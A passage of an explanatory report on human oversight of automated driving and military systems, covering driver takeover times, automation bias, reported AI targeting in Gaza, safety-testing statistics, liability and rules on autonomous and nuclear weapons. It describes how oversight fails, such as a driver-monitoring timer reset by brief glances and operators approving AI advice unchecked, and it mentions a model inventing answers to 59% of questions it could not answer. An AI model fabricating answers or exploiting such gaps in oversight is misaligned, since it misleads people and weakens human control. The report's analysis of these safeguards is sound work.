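| Several minutes | Question the warning itself and wait for another sensor | Petrov in 1983 |

### How long drivers need

Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the moment a hazard appears, to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026).

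People take control of a car faster when the situation is urgent. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a driver who is looking at a screen when an alarm sounds and a collision is close needs 2.15 seconds. The estimate rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device, and to 3.43 seconds if nothing is urgent. EE World Online reports that drivers in one experiment without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

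Ordinary drivers would probably be slower than these averages. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers respond about a second faster in their second takeover. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Four manufacturers reported much faster takeovers on real roads, averaging 1.14 seconds, but those drivers were probably trained testers watching for trouble.

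Drivers need longer to understand the scene than to grab the wheel. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were going faster or slower than their own. Participants placed the cars about as well after 7 to 12 seconds as after 20, but their judgment of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who only needs to brake can manage with less time, but one who wants to change lanes needs to know how fast the car behind is approaching.

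*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016) tested whether drivers notice dangers that have not yet emerged. Drivers in a simulator spent more than a minute on a task inside the car, without looking at the road, and then took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than the four-second group. Lu and colleagues write that people needed at least eight seconds' notice to do as well as if they had been driving all along.

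### Why a late request is no safeguard

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h signals its driver to take over five seconds before it would hit a stationary lorry. The brakes must take hold 1.7 seconds before impact, as calculated earlier, so the driver has 3.3 seconds to respond. The average driver would manage that, but a minority take much longer. If takeover times follow a lognormal curve, which allows for these slow responses, and have a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds (an assumed value), about a quarter of drivers would brake too late.

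Ten seconds' notice would cut that share to under 1%, but the car would have to recognise the lorry from 278 m away. A car that could do that would not need the driver, because it can stop in about 50 m. A takeover request is useful for limits the system can predict, such as the end of a mapped road, but not for obstacles it detects late or not at all.

Liang and colleagues found that studies recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds' notice to take over, depending on the situation. But *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars in which the takeover requests came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

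Sometimes the driver gets no request to take over. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas after crashes in which the self-driving feature failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. Tesla's system is Level 2, so its drivers are supposed to watch the road even without an alert.

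### Watching without driving

The safety driver in Tempe was looking down towards a phone until about one second before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. She took hold of the wheel almost at the moment of impact and braked afterwards. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars some months before the crash.

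Ordinary drivers have made the same mistake with hands-free systems. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph and killed three people. Ford's BlueCruise system was steering and controlling the speed. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before impact, although in both cases a car ahead had just swerved round the stationary car. The NTSB found that both drivers had adequate opportunity to see and avoid the danger. One was using the car's infotainment screen. The other was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone and driving about 27 mph over the limit.

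Ford's cars use a camera to check where the driver is looking, but a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer. If such a timer ran for five seconds, a driver who glanced up every four would never get an alert. The camera also could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or looking at a phone held in front of it. The NTSB asked Ford to count short distractions over a longer period. Because drivers could turn off automatic emergency braking, it also asked Ford to keep the braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

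These crashes do not show that hands-free driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers had covered a billion hands-free miles by autumn 2026. But the NTSB found that manufacturers do not learn of every crash, so nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate from that figure.

There is better evidence that people become less attentive. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which people drove cars with Pilot Assist for about a month. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off, even though it required their hands on the wheel. In two of the three groups, distraction with the system on increased in the second half of the month. In September 2026, NHTSA also began investigating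 openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

A driver who can override a system can also override it wrongly. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, Condon reports.

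### What remote staff can do

Cummings describes two kinds of remote staff for driverless cars. Some interpret a confusing scene and send the car commands, while others drive the car from a remote cockpit. Because she counts all self-driving as human-assisted, she rejects any claim that AI drives better than people.

In 2024, Waymo described a more limited role for its remote staff. It said that a car can send them a question, such as which lane is open, and that the car's software considers the answer alongside its sensor data. The software remains in control throughout.

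This dispute affects how people read the crash statistics, which measure cars and staff together, but it makes little difference in an emergency, because the car's software makes the split-second choice whichever side is right. Even a driver in the car needs about two seconds to take over, and at 17 mph a car travels 16 m in that time. A remote worker also has to wait for the video to arrive and the command to travel back. Under UK guidelines, remote operators are expected to match the awareness and response time of a safety driver in the car, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. An operator who met that standard would still have been too late for the girl in Santa Monica.

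### What a veto is worth

Cummings also argues that weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight. That is true of a missile four seconds from a ship, but a drone flying at 180 km/h and detected by radar 30 km away leaves the operator ten minutes. Between these extremes, the value of human control depends heavily on what happens if the operator runs out of time.

Suppose software selects 100 targets, of which 90 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. An operator who finishes checking a target judges it correctly 90% of the time. If the operator doesn't finish, the system defaults to firing if the operator is on the loop and to waiting if the operator is in the loop.

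| Checks finished in time | Fires by default: friendly aircraft hit | Fires by default: missiles let through | Waits by default: friendly aircraft hit | Waits by default: missiles let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 73.8 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The two designs give the same results when there is enough time. When there isn't, the system follows its default in most cases, and a veto saves fewer than two of the ten friendly aircraft. If the system waits for a human, 73.8 missiles get through. A ship facing real missiles could not accept that, which is why crews switch to automatic fire in a heavy attack.

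The table assumes that an operator who runs out of time does nothing. If the operator instead approves every unchecked target, the system that waits produces the same results as the one that fires by default, even though it still officially has a human in the loop.

An experiment supports requiring human approval when there is time for it. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people supervise up to four simulated drones. The software either waited for consent, acted unless the person objected, or left the work to the person. Performance was clearly better when the software waited for consent than with either alternative, though 12 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

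Operators also need data the software has not already misinterpreted, and a stop command that takes effect in time. The Gettysburg's crew lacked reliable identification data, and the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 could no longer stop the launch once the launchers were ready.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias usually give people a reliable aid and then make it fail. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that warned them of problems. When the computer gave no warning, those students missed 41% of the problems, while students without a computer missed 3% of the same ones. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

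Professionals make both errors too. Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, and the pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although no other instrument indicated a fire. More experienced pilots were less likely to notice the failures, perhaps because they had learned not to check equipment that had been reliable for years.

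Few published experiments involve serving military personnel, so most evidence on military decisions comes from civilians in military scenarios. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust AI more without helping them spot its errors.

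In another experiment, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed people brief images and asked them to distinguish enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

Rice and Keller (2009) found that people tend to rely more on an automated aid under time pressure. This can be sensible, because an aid that is right 90% of the time is a better guide than a hurried person who is right 70% of the time. But a person who simply follows the aid adds no protection in the 10% of cases where it is wrong, so commanders should not count that person's approval as a second check.

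Operators may also have personal reasons to agree with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides it can expect the blame, while one who follows its bad advice can blame the machine.

### Deadlines that people create

Amoroso and colleagues call time pressure inherent when it comes from something no commander can change, such as a missile's speed. They call it induced when an organisation creates it by expecting staff to keep up with the machine.

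Israel's reported use of AI to suggest bombing targets in Gaza has been cited as an example of induced pressure. In 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported on a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The magazines also reported that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Confirming that a target is male would not reveal that the system had mistaken a civilian man for a militant.

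The Israeli military disputed this account, telling the Guardian in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and military orders.

If the reports are accurate, the 20 seconds were mostly a choice about staffing and pace. If software suggests 100 targets a day, one person spending 20 seconds on each can review them all in 33 minutes. Ten people working eight hours each could spend 48 minutes on every target. Some targets move, which creates a real deadline, but that would not justify the same short review for all targets.

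Incentives can make the pressure worse. An officer told the magazines that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found in an experiment that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Rewarding reviewers for the number of approvals gives them the opposite incentive.

### Which remedies work

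**Showing uncertainty.** McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continuous updates on the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more willing to change a wrong decision than those who knew only its overall reliability. Such updates help only if people have time to read them and the confidence scores match how often the system is right, which detectors' scores often fail to do in unfamiliar conditions. Even good software will leave some uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting a coin toss, because more data can establish the odds but not the next result.

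Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. In another experiment, training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but did not help them notice problems that the aid had missed. Adding a second person reduced neither error. A crew therefore needs to practise with missing warnings as well as false ones, and a second operator looking at the same screen may add little.

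**Setting limits in advance.** A commander can restrict automatic fire to a small area and a short period. If harmless aircraft are spread evenly, a system that covers a radius of 20 km for ten minutes will encounter 1/900 as many of them as one that covers 100 km for six hours. US policy requires autonomous weapons to stay within the area and period their commanders intend. A weapon that can't do so must stop or seek further instructions. Such limits also make the software easier to test, because engineers know the conditions in which it will operate. But the limits depend on a forecast of who will enter the area, as do the rules that Aegis crews write in advance. Such forecasts can become outdated, as when the Gettysburg's flight plans changed during the night.

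One safeguard is to make inaction the default, which for cars usually means stopping. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, some drivers were allowed to sleep while the car drove itself. The car gave them 30 seconds to take over and then stopped, so safety did not depend only on the driver waking quickly.

Waiting is much riskier for a ship under attack, but governments can often choose a response between doing nothing and firing. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) proposes asking whether a response is visible to others, is reversible, creates commitments or closes off later options. Calling advisers to a secure line passes all four tests, so a leader can do it on weak evidence. Sending bombers into the air is reversible but visible, so the other side may take it as preparation for an attack and raise its own alert level.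 The raised alert could then seem to confirm the original warning.

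## What must be shown before such systems are used

If a supervisor has too little time to correct a machine, most of the checking has to happen before anyone switches it on. Regulators and commanders must decide how much testing is enough, which is hardest when failures are rare and deadly.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If some value of p would make that chance less than 5%, testers who see a clean record can rule out that value with 95% confidence. The limit is where the chance equals 5%:

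(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% after 300 trials without a failure. The rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. An automated car would therefore have to cover 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, and 500 million to show that it was twice as safe. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made a similar calculation in 2016 and concluded that test driving alone could not prove such cars safe before they went on sale.

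Waymo's fleet has now driven more than 250 million miles, but its record is not free of fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Regardless of who caused it, one death in 270 million miles raises the upper limit on the death rate from 1.1 to about 1.8 per 100 million miles. The evidence on injury crashes is much firmer because there are far more of them.

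The rule also assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions. If 3,000 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need 20 months to cover 250 million miles. Companies update their software much more often than that, so they have to argue separately that each new version is at least as safe as the last.

Nuclear warning is much harder to test, as the table shows.

| Record without a failure | What it shows with 95% confidence |
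|---|---|
| 250 million miles without a death | Fewer than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles |
| 40 years of nuclear warning without a false alarm | Less than one false alarm every 13 years |
| 300 rocket launches, all detected | Fewer than 1% of such launches missed |
| No real nuclear attacks | Nothing about the share of attacks missed |

The sensor in the earlier example gave a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Confirming that rate would take about 820 years of operation without a false alarm. Engineers can speed this up by replaying old sensor data through new software, but the recordings contain only the conditions of the years in which they were made.

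Space launches and missile tests give warning crews real rockets to detect, but these are usually single rockets from known sites, and nobody is jamming the sensors. Testers can simulate as many attacks as they want. If the software detected all of 3,000 simulated attacks, its miss rate would be below 1 in 1,000, but only for attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

### What driverless cars suggest about testing weapons

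Cummings argues that militaries must test AI weapons physically, citing the record of driverless cars. Developers had anticipated missed detections and bad plans, she writes, but these caused only 17% of the 2023 crashes in California. The other 83% involved possible false detections or unexpected actions by other people, and those problems emerged only on real roads. A military that relied on simulation could first discover similar problems in combat.

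She therefore wants governments to build physical test ranges, share the cost with companies and certify weapons before use. She considers a ban impractical because civilian products use the same AI.

Cummings's main point also applies well to military defence. A simulation contains only what its designers imagined or copied from recordings, and false detections can come from details they left out, such as glare from a low sun. But Cummings overstates how unexpected these failures were. She acknowledges that researchers have long known about false detections, and by 2018 Uber had built a one-second braking delay into its test car to limit braking in response to them. Road driving mainly showed how often the problem occurred and how drivers behind the car reacted.

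Her argument does not make simulation useless either. Waymo tests collision avoidance entirely in simulation, but it can draw on many millions of miles of real driving to make the simulated traffic realistic. Militaries have fewer recordings of real engagements, so they need test ranges more. But a range provides few trials, and sixty engagements without a mistake would show only that the error rate was below 5%.

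An adversary who adapts weakens the evidence further. Other drivers do not change their behaviour to defeat Waymo's software, so its performance last year is a reasonable guide to its performance next year. But an opponent who learns that a weapon overlooks camouflaged vehicles will camouflage more of them, and the failure rate will rise even though the software has not changed. Testers on a range can play the opponent, but they can only try tricks they know or can invent.

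A range test could also have missed the combination of faults behind the Gettysburg shootdown. Testers normally start with working equipment and a briefed crew, while the Gettysburg had failing identification equipment and a flight plan that changed during the night. Patriot's problems identifying friendly aircraft did appear in exercises, but nobody properly fixed them. Testing therefore needs to come with a duty to act on the results. Cummings adds that sharing accident reports helped airlines solve problems with automation in the 1990s, but driverless-car companies don't share what they learn.

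Some of her warnings about generative AI, which produces text or images, are more dated than others. She considers it unsuitable for weapons because it invents answers, reasons poorly about space and mathematics, and cannot check its own work. Most of her evidence dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns models such as GPT-4. The 53% accuracy she gives for spatial reasoning comes from a study of image generators.

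The claim about mathematics is out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its models, of a conjecture open since 1991. The claim about spatial reasoning needs retesting. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive grid puzzles, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. But Artificial Analysis found that the model still made up answers to 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. None of these results shows how well a model would interpret radar tracks with ten seconds to respond.

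### The competent and careful driver

Road regulators often use a good human driver as the standard. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, such as motorways. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide what is preventable, the regulation describes a "competent and careful" driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking.

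At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the gap shrinks by 16 m in that time. A system with a delay of 0.3 seconds would lose only 4 m, so it could beat this driver just by reacting faster. As with Waymo's NIEON model, comparing a system with the regulation's driver model tests its reaction, but not whether the car should have approached more slowly.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a broader version of the standard. It requires the government to set safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Because the act does not define care by reaction time alone, inspectors could ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down outside a school. But inspectors could reasonably disagree about the answer, so the standard is harder to test. It is also stricter than matching the average crash rate, because that average includes drunk and distracted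 drivers.

The global regulation for automated driving systems that the UN forum adopted in June will not bind carmakers in the United States unless the US regulator, NHTSA, writes its own rule. NHTSA has given few details of its plans. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the US delegation supported the regulation, as did China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and the UK.

US safety standards mostly test the vehicle's hardware. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in cars that no human will ever drive, though these cars would still have to stop within the same distance. According to Covington, NHTSA considers it "an independent question" whether the software brakes at the right moment. FMVSS 127, the rule on automatic emergency braking, is an exception because it also tests the decision to brake.

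NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports to find bad decisions. Its standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and to report the most serious ones within five days. In May 2026, it opened an investigation into the driverless-car company Avride because of such reports and video footage. The crashes in Texas raised doubts about how Avride's cars changed lanes and responded to vehicles or stationary objects ahead.

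Crash reports reveal such problems only after the cars are on public roads. They also leave out near misses and sudden stops that didn't end in a crash. The order does not require companies to report how many miles each fleet drives, so NHTSA cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

### Who is liable when software chooses

Liability depends largely on whether a human was supposed to be driving. With a Level 2 system, the driver normally remains responsible, but a court can divide the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

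If nobody was driving, victims usually have to claim against the company that operates the car or the one that made it. In the United States, a design defect claim often depends on showing that a safer design was feasible. If the hazard appeared suddenly, the dispute could be over the threshold at which the car brakes. The victim's lawyers might argue that a lower threshold would have made the car brake in time, and the company might reply that it would have caused more rear-end crashes. Few victims could test either claim without the company's data.

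In Britain, victims can avoid most of this argument. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 act also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drove itself. New European Union product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

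Criminal law has so far focused on individuals. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber's design and staffing choices also contributed to the crash. If only the person on the loop faces criminal liability, a company has less reason to fix a design that depends on that person's constant attention.

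### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

US Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for autonomous weapons but "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said when the current version was issued (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Department of Defense must review a weapon again if its algorithms or the countermeasures it is likely to face change substantially. This partly addresses the problem of outdated test results, but the directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials.

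President Trump ordered the update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a review every year. No revised text appears to be public. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods and an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. At the same time, it tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

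In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, hoping that the host country would expel US forces. The Pentagon is under pressure to move faster, especially against drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

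Senior officials can waive the directive's review when a military need is urgent. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The weapon could already be in use by the time Congress is told.

Congress may also write some of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act. The draft would require autonomous weapons to let operators intervene and to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would test them against "adaptive adversaries", and a central repository would collect failures and near misses, including the kinds of events that NHTSA's crash reports leave out. However,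 the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to most software that only warns or advises. The House draft would go further by requiring guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The House passed its version of the defence act on July 22, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), but neither version was law in early December.

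### International talks and legal reviews

The Congressional Research Service (2026) described growing calls from states and campaign groups to regulate or ban autonomous weapons internationally. Government experts have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, backed further consultations by 166 votes to three in December 2024, but its resolutions are not binding. Both sets of talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they leave out most advisory software.

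A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified that addition but reviews weapons under its own policy.

A legal review of a weapon needs the same evidence as a safety test. A lawyer cannot judge whether the weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them, and in what conditions. The review can go out of date when engineers retrain the software.

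It is less clear whether this duty covers software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring many decision-support systems under review. Such a review would make sense where users have only seconds to question a recommendation, because the software then largely determines what gets hit. It would be harder to justify for a general intelligence tool that analysts can check over several days.

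### Striking back at an attack that was not real

The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. On a strict reading, a state that responds to a false alarm acts unlawfully, even if its mistake was sincere. The International Court of Justice leaned towards this reading in a 2003 case about US attacks on Iranian oil platforms. It called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective", with no room for a state's discretion.

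Some lawyers would excuse an honest mistake, or at least an honest and reasonable one, as putative self-defence. Amoroso and colleagues write that scholars have explored the question little, and mostly in connection with cyberattacks. The court could have ruled on it when Iran brought the Vincennes case, because the United States said its crew had acted in self-defence. But the two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

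If the law takes into account whether a government's belief in an alarm was reasonable, testing the system beforehand matters legally as well as technically. A government that acted on poorly tested software, or did not wait for a reading from an available second sensor, would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable.

Even if the mistake were excused, the response could still be unlawful, because self-defence must also be proportionate. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. It could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake, and it adopted that position only by its president's casting vote.

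### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions and suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states. The statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and does not restrict AI in the warning systems that inform the decision.

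In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had already made a broader pledge to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover both warning and advice. But an officer who approved an AI assessment without time to check it might still satisfy the wording.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. The US defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate's draft for 2027 would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang reports that the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

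| Measure | Launch decision | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Covered | Covered in principle |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| US defence act for 2025 | Covers carrying out the decision | Mostly not covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Covered | Partly covered |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Covered | No ban |
| Fail-safe reviews (proposed) | Covered | Covered |

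A rule that only requires people to control the launch decision would have changed nothing in the four false alarms described earlier, because people already controlled that decision and the errors arose before it. The rule is still worth having because it excludes fully automatic retaliation, but it does not prevent these earlier errors, which are the more likely cause of a mistaken launch.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes fail-safe reviews as independent, periodic checks for anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. It argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if that person relies on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that the person has no time to do otherwise. It recommends that every nuclear-armed country hold such reviews and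 that they cover AI used in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

Reviewers can look for weaknesses in systems that nobody can test against real attacks, without waiting for a failure. They could ask whether test data can enter the live system, as it did in 1979, or whether a foreign launch notice would reach the radar crew. The United States completed a fail-safe review in 1992, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. But reviewers can overlook a weakness, and secrecy limits how far outsiders can check their work. Each country would also review only its own systems, although a false alarm in one country could lead it to destroy another.
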